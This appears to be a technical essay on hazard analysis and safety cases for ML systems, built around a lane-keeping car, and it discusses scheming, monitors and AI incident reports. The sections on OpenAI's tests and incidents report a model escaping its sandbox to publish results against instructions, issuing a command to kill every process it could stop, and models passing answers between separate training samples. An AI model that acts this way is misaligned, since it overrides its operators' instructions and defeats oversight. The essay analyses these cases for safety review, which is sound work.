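Reviewers can judge whether a mitigation fits its hazard only if they have the details of both. In many projects, safety engineers record hazards in one document and requirements engineers record the mitigations in another. *Hazard Relation Diagrams* (Tenbergen, Weyer and Pohl, 2018) warns that reviewers may then rely on their own opinions about a hazard instead of the documented facts.

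Their solution starts with an activity diagram, a flow chart of the steps in a function. They add the hazard, its trigger conditions and the safety goal, and draw a border around the requirements meant to mitigate it. A simplified version for lane keeping might look like this:

```
 Hazard: unintended lane departure
 Trigger conditions: old line visible
                     AND new line in force
 Safety goal: stay inside boundary in force
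                     |
 +-- Mitigation -----v------------------+
 | Detect cones -> Compare with lane    |
 | estimate -> Hand over if they differ |
 +-------------------|------------------+
                     v
              Steer the car
```

A reviewer can check each trigger condition against the steps inside the border. In this case, a reviewer looking at the diagram would naturally ask about roadworks that have no cones.

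Tenbergen's doctoral thesis of the same name (2017) reports four experiments on whether these diagrams improve reviews, compared with an ordinary activity diagram and the matching row of a hazard worksheet. The participants, nearly all students, judged ten proposed mitigations for hazards in an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Five of the mitigations were adequate, and the other five contained mistakes that still allowed the hazard.

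Tenbergen measured objectivity by the reasons participants gave. A reason counted as hazard-based if it mentioned the mitigation, the trigger conditions or the safety goal. Reasons about only the drawing's syntax or general meaning did not count. The table lists the result for hazard relation diagrams first.

| Experiment | Participants | Type of review | Hazard-based reasons | Correct judgements |
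|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | Individual, one format each | 7.92 v 4.33 per person | 62% v 65% |
| 2 | 40 | Group, one format each | 22 of 32 v 8 of 21 | 3 of 5 v 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 31 | Individual, both formats | 3.74 v 2.22 per person | Adequate: 70% v 51%; inadequate: 70% v 43% |
| 4 | 52 | Group, both formats | 12 of 14 v 4 of 19 | 4 of 4 v 1 of 5 |

The effect on reviewers' reasons is consistent, but it is weak evidence of objectivity. The new diagrams put the trigger conditions and safety goal in front of reviewers, who could be expected to mention them more often. Accuracy matters more, and the results on it conflict. The largest experiment found no significant difference, while the third found a large one. The fourth is too small to settle the matter, and in one of its four answers counted as correct, the reviewer appears to have approved an inadequate mitigation.

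Reviewers in the first experiment also found the new diagrams less confusing and felt somewhat more capable at the task, but they made no fewer mistakes. A clear diagram could therefore make a reviewer overconfident. In the third experiment, reviewers using the ordinary documents recognised only 43% of the inadequate mitigations, which is worse than guessing. Reviewers using the new diagrams still approved 30% of the inadequate mitigations. Neither of the experiments with individual reviews found a significant difference in total reviewing time.

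The experiments have other limits. Most participants had little or no experience with automotive software, and all four experiments used the same cruise-control specification. Tenbergen taught some of the students and moderated the group reviews in the second experiment, while a colleague watched for undue influence.

All four experiments concerned conventional embedded systems with no trained model, where a reviewer can often tell from the logic whether a mitigation would work. For the lane-keeping car, however, only tests can show how often the detector misses cones, even if the step "detect cones" looks adequate in the diagram. The diagrams are a promising way to find missing or irrelevant requirements, but reviewers would also need the test results.

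### Turning doubts into defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Reviewers often write one as a sentence beginning with "unless", which turns a vague concern into something specific enough to investigate. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

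They searched two decades of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters and grouped what they found into seven categories. The table applies these categories to the claim that an old marking rarely causes the car to leave its lane.

| Category | Lane-keeping defeater: "unless..." |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | the only support is that nobody has reported such a departure |
| Context | a workshop has replaced the windscreen and misaligned the camera |
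| Validity of evidence | the testers visited every site in dry weather |
| Requirements | "old marking" does not cover lines hidden under black paint |
| Structure | the camera and radar share a power supply |
| Adversary | somebody paints a false line |
| Uncertainty | a kind of marking exists that nobody on the team has seen |

Some of these defeaters are also causes that the analysis missed. If the cause analysis does not include the misaligned camera, the team should add it, as well as answer the doubt in the safety argument. The dry-weather tests, however, could not make a car leave its lane. They only weaken the evidence, so the remedy is more testing.

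Gohar and colleagues based the taxonomy on only six safety arguments from ten papers, including some they wrote for small drones. They applied it to another drone case but left user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it helps reviewers find more problems. The categories also overlap, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a fixed list could discourage people from thinking of new doubts. Reviewers could reduce that risk by writing down their own doubts first, then using the categories to look for gaps.

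### What was missing from DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model must be able both to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. Tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities.

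Barrett and colleagues praised the clear structure of the argument, but they could not find many of the documents that normally accompany a safety case in established industries. The last column gives a lane-keeping equivalent, with illustrative figures.

| Document | What the reviewers found | Lane-keeping equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | No boundary or target deployment; unclear whether the system included tools and long-term memory | A boundary around the camera, ML component, controller and steering motor |
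| Hazard log | Three threats described in prose, without a structured record of causes, consequences and severity | A numbered list of causes of lane departure |
| Risk target | None | At most 0.00005 departures an hour from old markings |
| Criticality class | None | An ISO 26262 integrity level, from A to D in order of strictness |
| Links from requirements to tests | Detailed tests, but no links to safety requirements or required confidence levels | The traceability table |
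| Summary of remaining risk | None | The total rate of departures with all barriers in place |
| Conditions for a new review | Validity for "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable criteria | A new review after any change of camera or model |

These findings apply only to what DeepMind published. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and acknowledge that the documents may exist internally. They also could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. A research paper would not normally include a hazard log, but without one an outside reviewer can't check whether the three threats are the only important ones.

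The reviewers also challenged the safety case's assumption that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues point to two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a strong counterexample, but the Knight Capital loss is a weaker one because it was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

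### Estimating how many causes the reviewers missed

A review team can use its members' separate lists to estimate how many causes nobody has found. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 causes and reviewer B finds 24, with 18 in common. Together they have found 36 causes (30 + 24 − 18).

B found 18 of A's 30 causes, or 60%. If B was equally likely to find any other cause, B's 24 causes are also about 60% of the total:

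N ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

The estimate is therefore 40 causes in total, including four not yet found. This calculation, called capture–recapture, comes from wildlife biology, where biologists mark the animals in one catch and count how many marked animals appear in the next. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed and decide whether to inspect again.

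With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of about five causes either way, although the total can't be lower than the 36 already found. The estimate also depends on how the team matches the two lists, since one reviewer might write "glare" where the other writes "low sun". If the team decides that three of the 18 matches are different causes, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48.

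Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the car has 60 causes, of which 20 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so each list has 26 causes. About 18 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 26 × 26 / 18, or about 38 causes instead of 60. If neither reviewer knows that converting a model to 8-bit numbers can change its output, that cause cannot affect the estimate.

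Reviewers who discuss their lists too early increase the overlap and lower the estimate further. Dividing the work raises the estimate. If one reviewer looks only at data and the other only at hardware, they will have few causes in common and the estimate will be much too high.

Because blind spots are so common, the team should treat 40 as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to bring in another reviewer, preferably one with different experience, but the team shouldn't take a low estimate as good evidence that the list is complete. The calculation also doesn't measure how dangerous the four missing causes are.

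### Language models as drafters

Large language models can list possible causes in minutes, but they were unreliable in the earliest trials. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two evaluations with older models in which at most about half of the outputs were correct.

Their own trial used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could also read the control diagram. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

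The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was about a satellite that could not collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to designing aircraft brakes. Excluding these 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios were useful. The example also came from a public handbook that the model may have seen in training.

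An analysis can also produce too many hazards to review easily. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to list hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails, and it produced 1,159 for less than $2. They merged these into 50 with human supervision. This was a worked example with no comparison group, but it suggests that much of the effort moves from writing the list to sorting it.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the sorting easier. A program attaches the most similar real incident reports to each scenario, so an analyst can see whether anything like it has happened. In the chosen set-up, 13% of the outputs were invalid, but the models were small ones from 2024, so this figure is not evidence of how current models would perform.

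Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial, reported in *SAFARI*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry and compared the models' answers with those of certified safety engineers. The collection has 3,000 cases, and they used 1,000 for testing. Each case describes a driving situation in which the car produces unintended drive force. The models had to describe the hazard, then rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and how easily people could avoid it. Together, these ratings determine the integrity level.

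The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at assigning the integrity level. The best score was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules, with no AI, scored 0.171, more than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought a collision was easy to avoid and assigned level B, while the model assigned D.

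Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to make the dangerous mistake of rating a case as needing no special safety requirements when it did need them. Among cases that the experts had rated A, B or C, the share with this error rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

For cause analysis, the descriptions of the hazards matter more than the ratings. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions plausible, but the best score for reproducing the experts' chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. The models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface, which are the triggering conditions that a cause analysis needs. The score may be somewhat unfair, though, because in one published example the experts mention a downhill road that isn't in the scenario printed above. The trial also covered only one malfunction, and stronger models may do better.

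### Language models as reviewers

The models may be better suited to checking somebody else's analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in five textbook examples. It found every link in the textbook and some that seem to be missing from it, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring a bystander. It also proposed some doubtful links, but a reviewer can dismiss those quickly.

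Wu and colleagues used another language model to mark the hazard descriptions. On a sample of 180 outputs, its marks agreed closely with those of certified engineers (rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95). However, the model was given the experts' answer, and nobody has such an answer when reviewing a new analysis.

Research on reviewing complete safety arguments is more recent. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), no earlier work had used language models to automate that task. Success is also hard to measure because experts disagree about what makes a criticism good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which two safety experts rated defeaters written by a language model, and their agreement was low.

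The lane-keeping team should use a language model only after the human reviewers have finished their lists of causes, so that its suggestions do not influence the reviewers. It should not use two runs of the same model as the two independent reviews in the capture–recapture calculation. The runs would miss mostly the same causes, and the large overlap between their results would make the list of causes look almost complete.

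The software around the model needs a review too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. The lane-keeping team could guard against these by storing the prompt and model version with every suggested cause and blocking the release of any report with unresolved errors.

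## Testing suspected causes and updating the analysis

A cause can seem plausible to every reviewer and still be wrong. An arrow from "few training images of old markings" to "distance estimate 1 metre too large" is a hypothesis. If it is true, changing only the number of those images will change the number of errors.

### Changing one cause at a time

The engineers need a different experiment for each kind of suspected cause, and they should decide before running it which result would count against that cause. All lane-keeping numbers here are illustrative.

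| Suspected cause | What the engineers change | What they keep the same | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old line is visible | Erase the line from recorded images | The rest of each image, and the model | The estimate is still 1 metre too large |
| Estimates arrive late | Inject a delay of 0.1 seconds in simulation | The road, speed and model | The car stays just as well centred |
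| Few training images show old markings | Add such images and retrain | The training settings and test scenes | The new model makes as many errors |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers shifts the estimate | Run the trained and deployed models on the same frames | The pre-processing | Both models give the same wrong estimate |

Editing an image can itself cause errors. Erasing a line, for example, leaves a smooth patch unlike anything in the training set, so the engineers should also erase a patch of plain road of the same size. If that changes the estimate just as much, they have measured the effect of the editing rather than of the missing line. Injecting a fault such as a delay shows how it would affect the car, but not how often it occurs.

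Changing one suspected cause at a time can also miss a real cause. The rounding error and the processing delay are each within the tolerance, so testing either one alone won't reveal a problem they cause together. The engineers need four runs: with neither error, with each one separately, and with both. Changing one cause at a time also misleads when two causes are present and each is sufficient, such as a camera fault and an old marking, because repairing only one doesn't remove the problem.

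### A retraining test

On 400 test scenes with old markings, the lane-keeping model gets the distance wrong in 40. The developers add 5,000 images of old markings and retrain, and the new model gets it wrong in 12. They train another model with 5,000 images of ordinary roads added instead, and it gets the distance wrong in 36.

The model trained with extra ordinary images is the control, because more data of any kind might have helped. Without it, the developers would credit the old markings with removing 28 errors. Compared with the control, the figure is 24, or 6% of the scenes. A simple calculation that treats the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percentage points, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

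But that interval does not account for variation between training runs. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If repeated runs with the ordinary images gave between 10 and 45 errors, the 12 errors could be due to chance. The developers should train several models on each dataset. If five models trained with old markings all made fewer errors than all five controls, chance alone would produce that result once in 252 times. With three models of each kind, it would do so once in 20 times.

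If the difference holds up, the developers have good evidence that the shortage of images contributed to the errors. They have weaker evidence that the old lines caused the difference, because images of roadworks also contain cones and work lamps, and the ordinary images do not. A better control would use images of roadworks where the crew had removed the old lines completely.

The test also does not show that the shortage was the only cause. Twelve errors remain, perhaps because of bad labels, and the 3% error rate is still three times the limit in the safety argument. The developers would have to test the model separately on ordinary roads to see whether the new images had made it worse there. If they chose the new images by studying the scenes the model had failed on, they need fresh scenes for the final test.

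### How many clean tests a claim needs

Even a model that makes no errors in a test may have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An error-free test on 400 scenes therefore supports an error rate of at most 0.75%, and claiming a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 error-free trials. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 trials would support only about 1 in 6,300.

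Each encounter with old markings counts as one trial, however many frames it spans, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. If the car meets old markings 0.02 times an hour, 30,000 encounters take 1.5 million hours of driving. Twenty test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need nearly 26 years. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each driving an hour a day, would need 15 days, but the function would already have to be on sale, unless it ran in the background without steering.

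Burton argues that a lower target rate requires a more exact estimate, and suggests gaining confidence by studying the causes, types and distribution of the errors. The argument about old markings similarly splits one very small rate into three larger ones that a team can measure. Burton also expects that no convincing argument will be possible for many applications until developers narrow the operating scenarios or accept that the function will be available less often.

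### Comparing explanations of a failure

After a failure, engineers start from the error and have to choose among several possible causes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes causal or explanatory arguments among five types that a safety case can use. A root-cause argument of this type compares rival hypotheses about an observed failure. The reasoning is abductive, meaning it infers the explanation that best fits the evidence.

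Suppose a test car crosses the temporary left line at roadworks on a wet night. The log shows an estimated distance to the line of 1.2 metres when the true distance was 0.2 metres, and the error lasted two seconds.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model measured to the old line | The error disappears when the engineers erase that line from the recording | It falls to 0.04 metres |
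| The model mistook a wet tar seam for paint | The error disappears when the road is dry | It is the same on a dry night |
| A workshop misaligned the camera | Estimates are wrong on other roads too | They are right on other roads |
| The estimate arrived late | It matches an earlier position of the car | The car was never 1.2 metres from the new line |

The old line is clearly the best of these explanations. The argument would be much weaker if the engineers had only erased the line and found that the error disappeared, because they would have had less reason to exclude the other explanations. It still doesn't rule out explanations missing from the table. The engineers also have to compare explanations for why the model learned to follow the old line, since either too few images or inconsistent labels could have caused this. The retraining test addresses that question.

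Lee and colleagues argue that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks cannot be interpreted in causal terms. Engineers therefore mostly have to distinguish between possible explanations by what each predicts about the outputs, instead of reading the cause directly from the network.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods, and gave some staff monitored access. The model did things that the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

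In one case, the model was asked to cut the number of training steps that a small language model needs, as measured by a public benchmark. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

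In the terms used for lane keeping, the conflicting instructions were the triggering condition and the sandbox was a barrier that failed. The sandbox had probably looked stronger than it was because earlier models stopped at the first obstacle. The lane-keeping monitor also looked stronger than it was when engineers tested it on random errors instead of the model's own errors.

OpenAI identified two gaps in its earlier approach. Its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and many of its safety controls checked one action at a time. In another case, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. An analyst who listed only dangerous single actions would have missed the problem.

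The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned longer. This is the closest the investigation came to a retraining test, but the published account gives no error counts and no comparison with an equal amount of other training.

Forgetting may not explain the GitHub case either. The model could have remembered the instruction about Slack and still given the benchmark's rules more weight. Repeating the task with a reminder just before the model publishes would help separate the two explanations. If it still published, forgetting would be an unlikely cause.

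Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases with a new monitor that examined the whole sequence of actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay with no alerts could therefore mean that the model did nothing wrong that time. Running each case many times, with and without the monitor, would deal with much of this problem.

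One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A hazard analysis should rate such an action by the damage it could have done, which may still be minor if nothing important was running there.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but without the number of comparable runs, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The company had also changed the tests, the training, the monitoring and the users' controls, so the result does not show which change helped.

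### Investigations as part of a safety case for training

A model that uses software tools can affect other computers during training, whereas a lane-keeping model in training cannot affect a road. The developer of a tool-using model may therefore need a safety case before it considers deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from 28 September 2026, takes this position. The company thinks structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

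The three parts of the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Investigations therefore belong in the safety case, alongside the safeguards. This requirement is sensible because an unexplained incident is a reason to doubt any claim that the safeguards work. To answer that doubt, investigators would need to report the rival explanations, the tests that distinguished between them and the claims that the incident had undermined.

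Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published a procedure for handling such incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them.

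Twelve business days may be enough time to describe what happened, but it is often too little to retrain a model and compare the results. An early report should therefore label its causes as suspected. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI attributed the incidents to insufficient security controls and to capabilities that grew faster than expected. Both explanations are plausible, but they are as broad as "insufficient data", and an engineer could not yet use them to decide what to change.

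In one of the six incidents, models used an internal file repository as a message board to exchange answers across training samples that were supposed to be separate. Any analysis that treated those samples as independent would have to be redone, just as a fault tree would if its monitor turned out to share the model's training data.

### When to reopen the analysis

A team should decide in advance which events reopen the cause analysis, because after release there will be pressure to treat each one as an exception. For the lane-keeping car, they would include:

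- a lane departure, or a driver's correction that prevented one
- a new model, dataset, camera, chip or software version
- an extension of the operational design domain, or a change on the roads, such as orange temporary lines
- a measurement that crosses its limit, such as the share of handovers to which drivers respond too late
- a cause found in another manufacturer's car that is missing from the list

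Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. The owner could run a fixed set of inputs every day and reopen the analysis when the outputs change.

Models that only staff can use also need triggers, as the GitHub case shows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's risk assessment to some internally deployed models, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

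### Finding the claims that a change affects

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, makes change impact analysis a separate phase, after the hazard analysis and the relevant stages of AMLAS. With a traceability table, the lane-keeping team can do it in four steps:

1. Mark the item that changed.
2. Mark all the evidence that the team produced with the old version.
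3. Mark every claim that relies on this evidence, and continue upwards to the claim about the hazard.
4. Repeat the tests, or explain why the old result still applies.

If the team replaces the model with the retrained one, the road authorities' records still support the claim that the car encounters old markings 0.02 times an hour. But the team needs to repeat the 8-bit comparison and measure the model's error rate again, because the weights have changed.

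The radar check's miss rate is easy to overlook, since nobody has touched the radar. But the team measured it at places where the old model went wrong. The extra images may have removed the easy errors and left 12 scenes in which cones are scarce, which are also hard for the radar. If the radar misses the cones in three of the 12, its miss rate is 25% instead of 5%. With drivers still responding too late in 20% of handovers, the barrier fails in 40% of cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), and the rate of departures is:

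0.02 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.00024 per hour

With the old barrier figure of 24%, the team would have calculated 0.000144. Both results exceed the limit of 0.00005, but the old figure would have understated the risk by two-fifths. The 25% comes from three misses in 12 scenes, a very small sample, so the team would need more scenes before relying on it.

### What operating data can confirm

Operating data are most useful for checking rates that the analysis assumed. They can show how often cars meet old markings and how quickly drivers take over. They can also test the limit of 0.00005 departures an hour. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence requires 60,000 hours (3 ÷ 0.00005) without a departure caused by an old marking. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would complete those hours in less than a day, but a longer period would be better because one day covers only that day's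 weather and roadworks.

The data are much less useful for showing that the model makes no errors, because cars record an error only when something detects it. If a stored map contains the same old line as the model's estimate, comparing the two raises no alarm. A driver who steers back early prevents the departure that would have revealed the error. The team can look for undetected errors by choosing 300 encounters at random and having people measure the distance to the right line in each recording. If they find no errors, the model's error rate on such encounters is probably below 1%.

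Silent errors can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI said its six reports covered behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. If both accounts are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for more than four months, and a count of known incidents during that time would have been too low.
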